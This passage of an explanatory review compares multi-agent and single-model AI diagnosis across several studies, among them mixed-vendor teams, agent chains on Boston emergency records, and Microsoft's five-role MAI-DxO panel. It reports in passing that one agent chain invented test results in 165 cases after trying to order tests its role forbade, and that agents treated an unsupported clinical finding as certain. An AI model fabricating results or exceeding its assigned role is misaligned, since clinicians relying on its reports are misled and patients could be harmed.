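The model o4-mini was one of the mixed team's doctors, supervised every team and also judged the answers, so Yuan and colleagues scored the RareBench answers again with BioLORD, a program that matches each diagnosis to the closest name in disease catalogues. The mixed team still came first overall, but its lead over the best single model's top-ten list shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8. On HMS, its lists were worse than those of the o4-mini panel. BioLORD is itself a crude judge, because it often marks a correct answer wrong when the answer names the gene and the reference describes the symptoms.

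A doctor also re-marked the HMS answers, because o4-mini had rejected some for being more specific than the reference. In one case, the reference was Sjögren's syndrome, an immune disease that dries out the eyes and mouth. The models had added that it was turning into lymphoma, a cancer, and the doctor accepted their answer because the patient had night sweats. That seems generous, because the two diagnoses would mean very different things to a patient.

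The mixed team put the right disease first in 16 or 17 of the 40 MME cases, whichever of the three models supervised. A panel of o4-mini doctors did so in six cases with o4-mini as supervisor and in 13 with Gemini. Gemini alone did so in 12, so this improvement, too, may come mostly from the supervisor.

Many of the study's "single-vendor" teams were partly mixed, because their supervisor model came from another company. The best team that used one model throughout was all Gemini, and its first choice was correct in 13 cases. The mixed team got three or four more right. This supports mixing models from different companies, but 40 cases covering 17 diseases are too few to settle the question.

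### How the mixed team recovered missed diagnoses

Yuan and colleagues counted "rescues", cases that the mixed team got right and a simpler system got wrong, and also counted losses, where the reverse happened. On MME, they report that the team rescued 22.5% of cases (nine of 40) from the strongest single model and lost none. These figures fit a comparison with Claude, which had the right disease on its list in 17 cases, because the team had it in 26. They don't fit a comparison with Gemini, which had it in 19, because nine rescues without a loss would have given the team 28. On the other sets, the team lost between 6.8% and 14.1% of cases that the simpler system had got right, so its net gains there were smaller than its rescue rates.

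The models' knowledge does seem to differ. Working alone, Gemini and Claude both succeeded on 13 MME cases, and at least one of them succeeded on 23, four more than Gemini's total. The o4-mini panel had the fewest successes of the three single-model panels, with 14, but seven of those were cases the Claude panel had missed.

Yuan and colleagues ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary from one run to the next, so two runs of Gemini would also rescue some of each other's failures. The study doesn't measure how many, so it is unclear how many of the mixed team's rescues came from using different companies' models and how many came from having another try.

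One published transcript shows step by step how a team reached the right diagnosis. The patient had a small jaw with a cleft palate, a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The right answer was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that combines a small jaw with gaps in the ribs. The o4-mini doctor spoke first and left the syndrome out. Gemini added it in third place, and Claude kept it there. The supervisor then asked the doctors to favour diseases in which the chest defect is a core feature, and o4-mini moved the syndrome to first. Gemini and Claude had each ranked it seventh when working alone, so the conversation did more than pass on one member's answer.

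In the next messages, Gemini began to treat "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a finding in this patient, and Claude called the detail a "game-changing finding". This is less reassuring, because the supervisor's opening message had mentioned only an abnormal chest, and rib gaps had come up only in the agents' own remarks about possible diseases. Yuan and colleagues' summary of the case includes rib gaps, so the detail was probably true, but the agents treated it as certain without any evidence in the transcript.

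In another case, the mixed team did worse than the copies of one model. A patient had stretch marks, abnormal blood fats and failing kidneys, and the correct diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. o4-mini ranked it first on its own, and a panel of o4-mini copies kept it first throughout. In the mixed team, o4-mini again ranked it first initially, but Gemini moved it down to sixth and Claude dropped it in favour of hormonal and fat-storage disorders. In the next round, o4-mini dropped it too.

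Merging the three models' separate lists by the 1/rank rule would have kept the kidney disease in the top eight, because o4-mini had ranked it first. That method needs only three model calls and no supervisor. Yuan and colleagues did not test it, so their study can't show whether discussion improves on merging the lists. The first transcript suggests that it sometimes does, but the second shows that discussion can also lose a diagnosis.

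### Whether extra computing explains the gain

Neither study gave the best single model as many attempts as the team had. Zöller and colleagues compared the combined answers of five models with one answer from each, and suggest that later work try self-consistency. Yuan and colleagues compared a team's whole conversation with a single model's one reply. A mixed team wasn't always the most expensive option, though, since some panels of Gemini or Claude copies cost more.

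Choosing a model's most common answer doesn't help when the model favours a wrong diagnosis. Suppose it gives the right diagnosis in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong diagnosis in 50%. The more attempts a program counts, the more likely the wrong diagnosis is to win. A different model might favour the right one, which is the best theoretical reason to run a second company's model rather than collect more answers from the first.

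The closest thing to a test at equal effort is Coburn and colleagues' comparison with 35 attempts, described earlier, although all their agents ran on one model. These are the figures for Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Arrangement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 53.1% | 47.2% |
| Five attempts, combined | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| 35 attempts, combined | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| 35 attempts with a judge | 49.9% | 44.7% |
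| Team of three agents | 56.2% | 53.3% |
| Team of five agents | 60.7% | 50.9% |

Increasing the number of attempts from five to 35 raised recall by only 1.3 points. Five agents using only one company's model raised it far more, even though giving them different specialist roles had hardly changed how closely their errors matched. This may be partly because each agent receives the others' suggestions before it votes, whereas each repeated attempt starts without any earlier suggestions.

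The result is less impressive for newer models. With GPT-5.4 nano, the team's recall rose from 48.8% to 60.8% but its precision fell from 42.8% to 35.7%, which implies that the list grew from roughly five diagnoses to eight. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 cases, recall rose by 4.4 points and precision fell by 5.2. A longer list nearly always catches more of the right diagnoses, so the fair comparison would be with a single model told to list as many conditions as the team did. Coburn and colleagues ran the matched-attempts test only on Qwen, where both measures improved.

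They also report that teams helped most on the hardest cases. On average across four models, a single answer contained none of the physicians' diagnoses in 89 cases, and in 48 of those the team found at least one. But the researchers selected these cases because the first attempt had failed. Almost any second attempt would have succeeded in some of them, and would also have failed in some cases where the first attempt had succeeded.

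A stronger objection to teams comes from a study in which a single model did better with less computation. In *Occam’s Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 915 DiagnosisArena cases to compare five open models that a clinic could run on its own server without an internet connection with two teams, one that voted and one that weighted its members. GPT-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, scored 4.68 out of 10 alone, and the weighted team scored 4.13. The single model's first choice was right in 51.6% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the weighted team's. The single model also did better on a safety score and took 30 seconds per case, compared with 200 for the voting team.

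Cai and colleagues call this "ensemble degradation" and blame the weaker models in the team. Gemma3-27B, for example, scored only 2.89 alone. Voting arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and two are right 40% of the time, and that the models are independent and never give the same wrong answer. If three-way disagreements are settled at random, the vote is right in 58.4% of cases, slightly worse than the best model alone. If the best model decides those disagreements, the vote is right in 66.4% of cases, so the rule for settling them determines whether this team does better or worse than its best member.

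It is difficult to know which member to trust. Cai's weighted team still did worse than its best model, whereas Zöller's learned weights at least let the group match its best member on first-choice diagnoses. Coburn's team had no record of accuracy behind its weights. It gave more weight to agents that proposed more diagnoses and used words such as "evidence" and "mechanism", which rewards a confident style as much as a correct answer. Zöller's approach is sounder, but it needs enough solved cases to measure each model's accuracy, and a hospital would have to repeat the measurements whenever a company replaced its model.

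## A chain of specialised models, tested on 2,400 hospital records

Most of the teams described so far were given a complete case to debate. In a hospital, someone must first decide which tests to run, and a team can give that job to a separate agent. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, built 26 chains in which one agent gathers information, another interprets it and a third makes the diagnosis. On average, the chains were no more accurate than single models. A chain made from the top scorer at each step came third from last. Most of the shortfall seems to have occurred because the first agent ordered too few tests, though Bedi and colleagues attribute it to poor compatibility between the models.

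### Where the cases come from

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) assembled the cases from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and called the collection MIMIC-CDM. All 2,400 patients had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Doctors had diagnosed appendicitis in 957 of them, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) in 648, pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) in 538 and diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) in 257.

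To avoid giving away the diagnosis, Hager's team dropped patients whose history already named the disease, kept only the findings from each scan report and not the radiologist's conclusion, and blanked out any remaining mention of the diagnosis. A system starts with the doctor's written history of the illness. It must request examination findings, blood tests and scans, and it gets no result if the hospital never ran the test.

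The models that Hager and colleagues tested this way, all based on the now outdated Llama 2, were less accurate when they had to request information. They were right in 46% to 55% of cases, compared with 59% to 68% when they received the relevant information at once. Doctors who received all the information for 80 of the patients did much better. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

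### What passes from one agent to the next

In Bedi's chains, the gathering agent reads the patient's history and requests one type of information at a time, for at most ten turns. A separate copy of GPT-4o searches the record for each request and returns the matching results. The interpreting agent labels each blood result high, normal or low. When the gathering agent signals that it has finished, the diagnosing agent writes a ranked list of conditions.

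Information can be lost at each step. The lookup returns only what the gathering agent requested, so a request for a blood count brings back nothing about the pancreas. The interpreting agent puts a slightly raised value and a dangerously raised one in the same class. In most chains it also got about one label in six wrong, though a few lines of ordinary code could assign the labels if given the normal ranges.

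The diagnosing agent can read the whole conversation, including the original numbers, so it can correct a bad label. But it can't order tests, so it has to diagnose without a scan if the gathering agent never requested one.

Other systems pass on less than the whole conversation. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for what teams lose when agents have to compress what they know into messages. Even an accurate message can do harm if it leaves out an important finding. Suppose a 50-year-old man has severe pain in the upper abdomen and a slight fever. His white cell count is high and his bilirubin is normal. His lipase, an enzyme that leaks from a damaged pancreas, is 1,900 units per litre (normal is below about 60). An ultrasound scan shows gallstones, but gas in the bowel hides the pancreas. The interpreting agent suspects the gallbladder and omits the lipase result from its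 message: "Raised white cells, normal bilirubin, gallstones on ultrasound."

Every statement in the summary is true, so a program that checked each one against the record would find no errors. The diagnosing agent puts cholecystitis first, which is reasonable given the summary, but the missing lipase result could reverse that ranking. Suppose that cholecystitis is three times as likely as pancreatitis on the summary alone, and that a lipase this high is 60 times as likely in pancreatitis as in cholecystitis. Including the result would then change the odds from 3 to 1 against pancreatitis to 20 to 1 in favour.

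*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used emergency records from the same hospital to test a system that gives a probability for every option instead of writing text. Withholding the results for lipase and amylase, another pancreatic enzyme, lowered the system's accuracy on patients with pancreatitis by 54 percentage points. Withholding the scan reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

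### Single models against chains

Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for writing the agents' instructions. They used half of the rest to choose a model for each step and the other 1,190 for the final test. The fairest comparison is between a model doing the whole job and a chain of three copies of it:

| Model | Alone | In all three roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 63.45% | 76.97% | +13.52 |
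| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 71.09% | 74.96% | +3.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 70.59% | 74.29% | +3.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 75.63% | 75.88% | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 73.95% | 72.44% | −1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 74.37% | 71.76% | −2.61 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.95% | 71.01% | −2.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 73.95% | 53.95% | −20.00 |

Four models did better in a chain than alone, and four did worse. The largest gain, by o3-mini, came from requesting more information. Working alone, the model almost never requested any and answered from the history. In the chain, an agent that only gathered information made more than five requests per patient. Telling the single model to order tests before answering might have worked as well.

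The eight single models averaged 72.1% and the 26 chains 72.3%. The top chain used Gemini 2.0 Flash to gather and interpret, and GPT-4o to diagnose. It scored 77.4%, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, a lead of 21 patients. Some of this lead may be luck, because taking the best of 26 chains and the best of only eight single models on the same cases favours the chains.

This chain cost less to run than the best single model, so extra computing doesn't explain its gain. The lower cost is unusual for agent systems. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports modest gains at more than ten times the tokens.

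### Why the best parts made a poor whole

Bedi and colleagues built the "best of breed" chain with GPT-4o to gather, GPT-4.1 to interpret and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose. It scored 67.7%, lower than any of the three models alone. In the top-scoring chain, Gemini gathered and GPT-4o diagnosed, the reverse of their roles in this one.

The researchers found 174 cases in which the top chain was right and the best-of-breed chain was wrong. In 81 of these, the best-of-breed chain had made up test results, and in 63 its gathering agent had stopped too early. Over the whole test, the best-of-breed chain made up results in 165 cases, compared with five for the top chain. Gemini would try to order a test, which its role didn't allow, and then make up a result that a doctor reading the answer would have seen.

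Two chains that mixed models from three companies were more accurate than the original, which used models from two. Replacing only GPT-4o, the gathering agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.2%, and replacing it with Llama 3.3 raised it to 72.8%. These results count against Bedi and colleagues' suggestion that information gets lost or misread between models from different families because they have different "communication styles".

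The gathering agent matters just as much when GPT-4o does both of the later jobs:

| Gathering agent | Blood tests requested per patient | Scans requested per patient | Pancreatitis | Cholecystitis | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.23 | 1.33 | 66.6% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.98 | 1.35 | 69.1% | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.83 | 2.02 | 65.1% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
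| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.67 | 1.05 | 72.7% | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.66 | 1.29 | 58.9% | 63.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.96 | 0.90 | 67.6% | 53.0% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o requested the fewest blood tests, and its chain did worst on pancreatitis, for which Bao and colleagues found two blood results very important. GPT-4.1 requested the fewest scans, and its chain did worst on cholecystitis, which doctors usually confirm with an ultrasound.

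The researchers chose GPT-4o to gather information because of how they scored that task. They divided coverage, the share of recommended types of test and examination that an agent requested, by the average number of tests. In the chains above, GPT-4o scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash despite finding out less. It covered 46% with about 3.5 tests, for a score of 0.13, while Gemini covered 71% with 6.4 tests, for a score of 0.11. Across all the systems, the score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). The researchers also required coverage above 50%. GPT-4o reached 64% when it worked alone on the first half of the cases, but fell below the minimum in a chain.

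The choice of diagnosing agent was also questionable. Gemini 2.0 Flash was chosen because it got 78% of cases right when it ordered its own tests. Nobody had measured how well it could diagnose from tests that another model had chosen, and it did this badly. Of the seven chains with GPT-4o as the gathering agent, the two that ended with Gemini scored 67% to 68%, and the other five scored 71% to 72%.

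So compatibility does matter, but it seems to be the smaller part of the problem. The best-of-breed chain scores nearly ten points below the top chains. Roughly six of those points are lost by having GPT-4o gather the information, and three or four by having Gemini diagnose from what GPT-4o gathered. Too little information can't be Gemini's only difficulty, because the researchers judged the gathering insufficient in just 84 cases, so Gemini must have made up results in at least 81 other cases.

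The evidence against mixing models in general is weak. The six chains that used three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.8% for chains that used two, but GPT-4o did the gathering in four of those six. The difference also wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yuan and colleagues found no general disadvantage when models from three companies discussed complete cases.

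A better orchestrator might have prevented some of the damage. When Gemini output a request for a missing test, the program could have sent it back to the gathering agent, but the chain ran in one direction only. Bedi's chains also had no agent to check whether the evidence was sufficient. On non-medical tasks, Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work.

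### What hospital records add, and what they still lack

MIMIC-CDM contains 138,788 laboratory results from 480 different tests, and an agent has to work out which few it needs, whereas a vignette's writer would already have chosen them. But a doctor had already questioned each patient and written down the answers that seemed important, which is why the single o3-mini got 63% of cases right while ordering almost no tests.

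Those histories come from discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know how the case ended. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a larger dataset from the same hospital, warns that such summaries may leave out distracting observations, alternative explanations and doubts. The agent also had help from radiologists. Their findings described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid in 83% of the appendicitis cases, so the agent didn't have to recognise this in an image.

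Because a record holds only the tests that doctors ordered, an agent gets no credit for thinking of a useful one they missed. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), another study of abdominal pain at this hospital, describes its own benchmark as a log of past care, not a simulator of other testing decisions. Hager and colleagues reasonably argue that the record should contain everything needed for a diagnosis, and that a useful system must cope when a test is unavailable. But this setup rewards agents for choosing the same tests as the doctors. It also leaves out the harm that unnecessary scans and delays can cause, since no patient is exposed to radiation or gets sicker while waiting.

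The restriction to four diseases is harder to justify. The agents could name any condition, and many of their wrong answers were conditions outside the four. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), an agent misdiagnosed 111 of 599 patients with one of the four diseases, and 74% of the wrong answers were other acute abdominal conditions. A system limited to the four would avoid those errors and score higher. It would also misdiagnose every woman with a twisted ovary, but its score would not reflect this because MIMIC-CDM has no such patients.

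The agents also can't question the patient, so if the doctor didn't write down when the man's pain started or how much he drinks, they have no way to find out.

### One model and two physicians on 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compares a single model, OpenAI's o1, with doctors on emergency records. The model came out in December 2024. The patients came from the same Boston hospital but were not limited to a few diseases. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that the researchers drew the cases at random from two weeks of emergency patients admitted to a general medical ward or to intensive care.

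Each record had three versions. The first, from triage, held the nurse's notes, the main complaint and the first vital signs. The second, from after the emergency doctor's assessment, added a fuller history, an examination, blood tests and scan reports. The third added the notes that doctors wrote on admission. For each version, o1 and two experienced physicians used the same text to list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians, who had determined the true diagnosis from the full record and later visits, graded the lists. A program had put all the lists into one format, and the graders could rarely tell which came from a model.

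The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, it was ahead of the first physician by only two patients, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant. The admission notes also contained the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so the model and the physicians could read what those doctors already thought. Triage is therefore the better test of independent diagnosis, although the nurse's record at that stage also included a presumptive diagnosis.

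With 76 patients and two physicians, the size of the lead is uncertain. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before settling their differences. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors more often decide how urgently to treat someone and where to send them than look for the exact diagnosis. The comparison physicians were internists who had only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside would also see how ill the patient looked. The sample leaves out people the hospital sent home, for whom a missed diagnosis can be especially dangerous. No treating doctor used the lists, unlike in some of the clinic studies covered later.

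Even so, one model working alone did at least as well as the physicians at every stage, so beating doctors on records like these is not evidence that teamwork helps. Newer models also leave a team less room to improve on its own underlying model. In Bao and colleagues' tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91% of cholecystitis cases and 99% of appendicitis cases, and its scores for the other two MIMIC-CDM diseases fell in between. Bedi's top chain ranged from 65% to 94% on the same four diseases. The studies selected and scored their cases differently, but much of the improvement probably comes from the newer model. On the 10,000 cases and 19 diseases of *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the larger single models scored 82% to 88%.

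Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right. Their tasks weren't medical, and their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results. Still, every model in Bedi's study scored above 45% when working alone, and the chains brought no gain on average.

A team of models could be useful even when a single model is strong. At triage, o1's list had no exact or very close diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients. More discussion of the same notes might have produced the right diagnosis for a few of them. For others, the deciding fact probably wasn't in the notes yet, and someone would have had to ask another question or order a test.

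## Microsoft's five-role diagnostic panel and the tests it orders

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must choose every question and test from there. One language model does this by playing a panel of five doctors. On hard journal cases, the panel was slightly more accurate than the same model working alone, and its tests cost much less. But the researchers gave the model far less guidance when it worked alone, so the five roles may not explain the difference.

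### Turning a journal article into a consultation

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and the test that Microsoft researchers built for it, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). SDBench uses 304 consecutive cases from clinicopathological conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. At these teaching meetings, doctors reason through a puzzling case before hearing the answer.

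Most of the tests described so far gave the system all the findings at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, in an interview in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). An SDBench case, by contrast, might open with only a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, haven't improved with antibiotics. The system can then ask questions, order tests or give its one allowed diagnosis, which ends the case.

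A gatekeeper model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It has the whole article, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It reveals a finding only if the request would have produced it in a real clinic. It rejects an order for "blood work" as too vague, and it doesn't interpret results.

Many sensible requests are for tests that aren't in the article. At first the gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but that showed the player that the real doctors had taken a different approach. The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, and the player can't tell that it is invented. An agent in SDBench therefore gets a result even for a test the doctors never ordered, which the hospital records in Bedi's study couldn't provide.

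A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would stay much the same |
| 3 | The right kind of disease with a major error, such as the wrong cause or site, or with an unrelated diagnosis added |
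| 2 | Only superficial features in common with the right answer |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

SDBench also estimates what each work-up would cost. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test. Another language model converts each test into an American billing code, and a program looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 list. Nori and colleagues also treat these prices as a rough measure of other burdens, such as discomfort and delay.

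Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should assess an agent's reasoning, the safety of its intermediate steps and its use of resources as well as its final answer. SDBench measures resource use but hardly assesses safety. For example, it adds the price of a needle biopsy beside the kidney to the total cost but doesn't account for the risk of bleeding.

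### One case, from first question to diagnosis

Each of the panel's five roles has its own job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
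- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist silently checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After this exchange, the panel decides whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It should give a diagnosis only when it is certain enough.

Nori and colleagues published one full transcript. The patient was a 63-year-old woman who was breathless and swollen, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen. The panel asked 15 questions in three batches. Its top-ranked diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in several organs. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissues and bones, and its third was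 lymphoma.

The panel's most important test in the next round measured the level of the antibody IgG4 in her blood. Dr. Test-Chooser added routine blood tests and two measures of inflammation. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone disease would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that the antibody test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order because the tests were cheap and none repeated another.

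Her IgG4 was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86. The panel moved IgG4-related disease from first to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease at the top. It then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, X-rays of her leg bones and a test of the biopsy for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, and the panel gave that diagnosis. A program then prompted the panel to confirm its answer or order more tests. The panel repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

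A test is worth ordering if its result would differ between the diseases still on the list. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a $50 blood test is positive in 90% of people with one and 10% of people with the other. Either result would make one disease 90% likely. A $1,500 scan that is positive in 95% of people with one and 5% of people with the other would make one disease 95% likely, a slight improvement for 30 times the price. A test that is positive in 70% of people with either disease would leave each disease 50% likely, whatever its price.

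The transcript shows no such calculation. The panel ranks the diseases without giving probabilities and calls tests cheap without giving prices. Each role gets a line or two in a single message, except Dr. Checklist, which is silent. A single model writes all the parts, although *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) describes the system as several agents that challenge one another. If the model writes them in one reasoning loop, as the transcript suggests, the standard panel would count as a single agent with elaborate instructions under Kim and colleagues' definition.

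### How the researchers checked the gatekeeper and the judge

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially inappropriate, but after discussion decided that none had given away the diagnosis. This is reassuring, but the true rate of leaks could still be as high as about 0.6% per reply (3/508). The woman's case took 21 replies, and at that upper limit, about 12% of cases that long would contain a leak.

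The invented results may also be clearer than those a real hospital would get. The transcript labels 12 of the 21 replies as synthetic, including the normal antibody level, the biopsy and the X-rays. A model that knew the diagnosis wrote all three. The biopsy showed textbook Erdheim-Chester disease, and the X-rays showed the typical pattern in both legs. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and real results are often ambiguous. The physicians checked for leaked clues, for interpretations, and for results that came too early or that nobody had ordered, but that review wouldn't catch results that were too clear.

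Clear results probably raise every participant's score, and help those who order many tests the most. The single model ordered the most expensive work-ups, so it may have benefited at least as much as the panel. The problem therefore casts more doubt on the 80% accuracy figures than on the comparison between the panel and the single model.

The cost estimate can also leave out scans whose results the panel gets by asking. In its third batch of questions, the panel asked the woman whether she had had any recent scans and what they had found. The gatekeeper answered with detailed CT and MRI findings, at no charge beyond the $300 visit. Ordering a new CT scan would have added to the bill. Checking for existing scans is good practice, and a real doctor would look them up in the record. But some of the panel's savings may come from getting results this way, and a single model could be instructed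 to do the same with one added sentence.

To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of the panel and 56 from human participants. They disagreed with the judge on whether five of the 112 diagnoses were correct, and in four of those the judge had rejected an answer the physicians accepted. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the panel's answers and 0.87 for the humans'.

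Such errors are far too rare to explain the gap between the models and the physicians, but the gap between the panel and o3 alone is much smaller. At that rate, five disagreements in 112 would become about 14 in 304, more than the number of cases by which the panel beat o3. Many errors would affect both systems and cancel out, but the judge still adds some noise to the comparison.

### The patient who drank hand sanitizer

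One patient in the benchmark developed new symptoms while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Working alone, o3 identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing suggested exposure to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking some. A test for toxic alcohols found raised acetone, which supported the diagnosis. The work-up cost $795, including at least $300 for the visit, so the panel reached the right diagnosis for less than a quarter of the price.

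The saving depended on a truthful reply. The gatekeeper answered from the facts in the article, but a real patient who has drunk hand sanitizer on a ward might well deny it. The panel would then have needed another reason to order the toxic alcohol test.

凤凰网's *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026), a Chinese press account of the later version, describes a similar contrast. A patient had weak legs and months of falls, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and settled on a vague mixture of causes. The panel identified a previous gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

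Both cases show how the panel could improve accuracy and cut costs at once. In the disagreements they read, Nori and colleagues found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, while o3 tended to stay with its first impression. They give no example in which o3 working alone was right and the panel abandoned the correct diagnosis. Almasoud's adversarial team often abandoned correct diagnoses, so the number of such cases matters as much as the successes.

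### Budgets and parallel panels

The standard panel includes Dr. Stewardship but has no fixed spending limit. In the budgeted version, a separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test and keeps a running total. The panel receives the estimates before the tests go ahead and can cancel any test.

The ensemble version runs several panels independently on the same case, then has another panel choose among their diagnoses. It is the only version that clearly fits the definition of a team, though its members do not communicate until the end. Its cost includes every test that any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once, and a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

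These are the results on the 304 journal cases. The o3 figures come from the 2025 preprint, and the GPT-5 figures from 凤凰网's account of the researchers' later manuscript:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
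| GPT-5 panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

With o3, the panel solved ten more cases than o3 alone. This gain was not statistically significant, but the 40% cut in costs was. The ensemble solved 21 more cases than o3 alone, a statistically significant gain, and cost slightly less.

*Science* published the later version on 22 October 2026, when GPT-5 was more than a year old. The GPT-5 panel's lead over GPT-5 alone, 4.3 percentage points, is about 13 of the 304 cases. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many cases each system solved that the other missed. If the panel solved 25 that GPT-5 alone missed, and missed 12 that GPT-5 alone solved, the difference would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 40 and 27, the net gain would be the same, but chance could easily explain it.

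The budgeted GPT-5 panel arguably had the more impressive result. It solved about six more cases than GPT-5 alone while spending 73% less on tests. Without a budget, the panel solved about another seven cases, but the average bill rose by $3,189. Over 304 patients, that is roughly $138,000 in tests for each extra correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying for a curable disease, but it would be harder to justify for one with no treatment.

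The developers could use 248 of the 304 cases while designing the original panel, so it might have been overfitted to them. They kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the design was final, and most of those were published after the models' training data ended. An o3 panel got 83.9% of the hidden cases right and kept its advantage over single models. Neither overfitting nor memorised articles seems to explain the results with o3.

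### Did the five roles produce the gain?

The single model worked from very short instructions. They covered how to format a question, a test order and a diagnosis, and included a direction to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." They had no directions to rank the possibilities, look for contrary evidence or consider costs.

The panel was instructed to do all of these and to order at most three tests per round. It also had the program that asked whether it was sure. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* lists a cost check and a check of the panel's own reasoning as part of the design. The comparison therefore changed the roles and the instructions at the same time.

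This matters most for the savings. The system told to avoid low-value tests spent less than the one told to run enough tests, which would probably have happened without any roles. A fairer baseline would be a single model told to keep three ranked diagnoses, try to disprove the first, ask questions before ordering tests, and choose the cheaper of two equivalent tests. In the headache study described earlier, changing the instructions turned a team's deficit into a lead.

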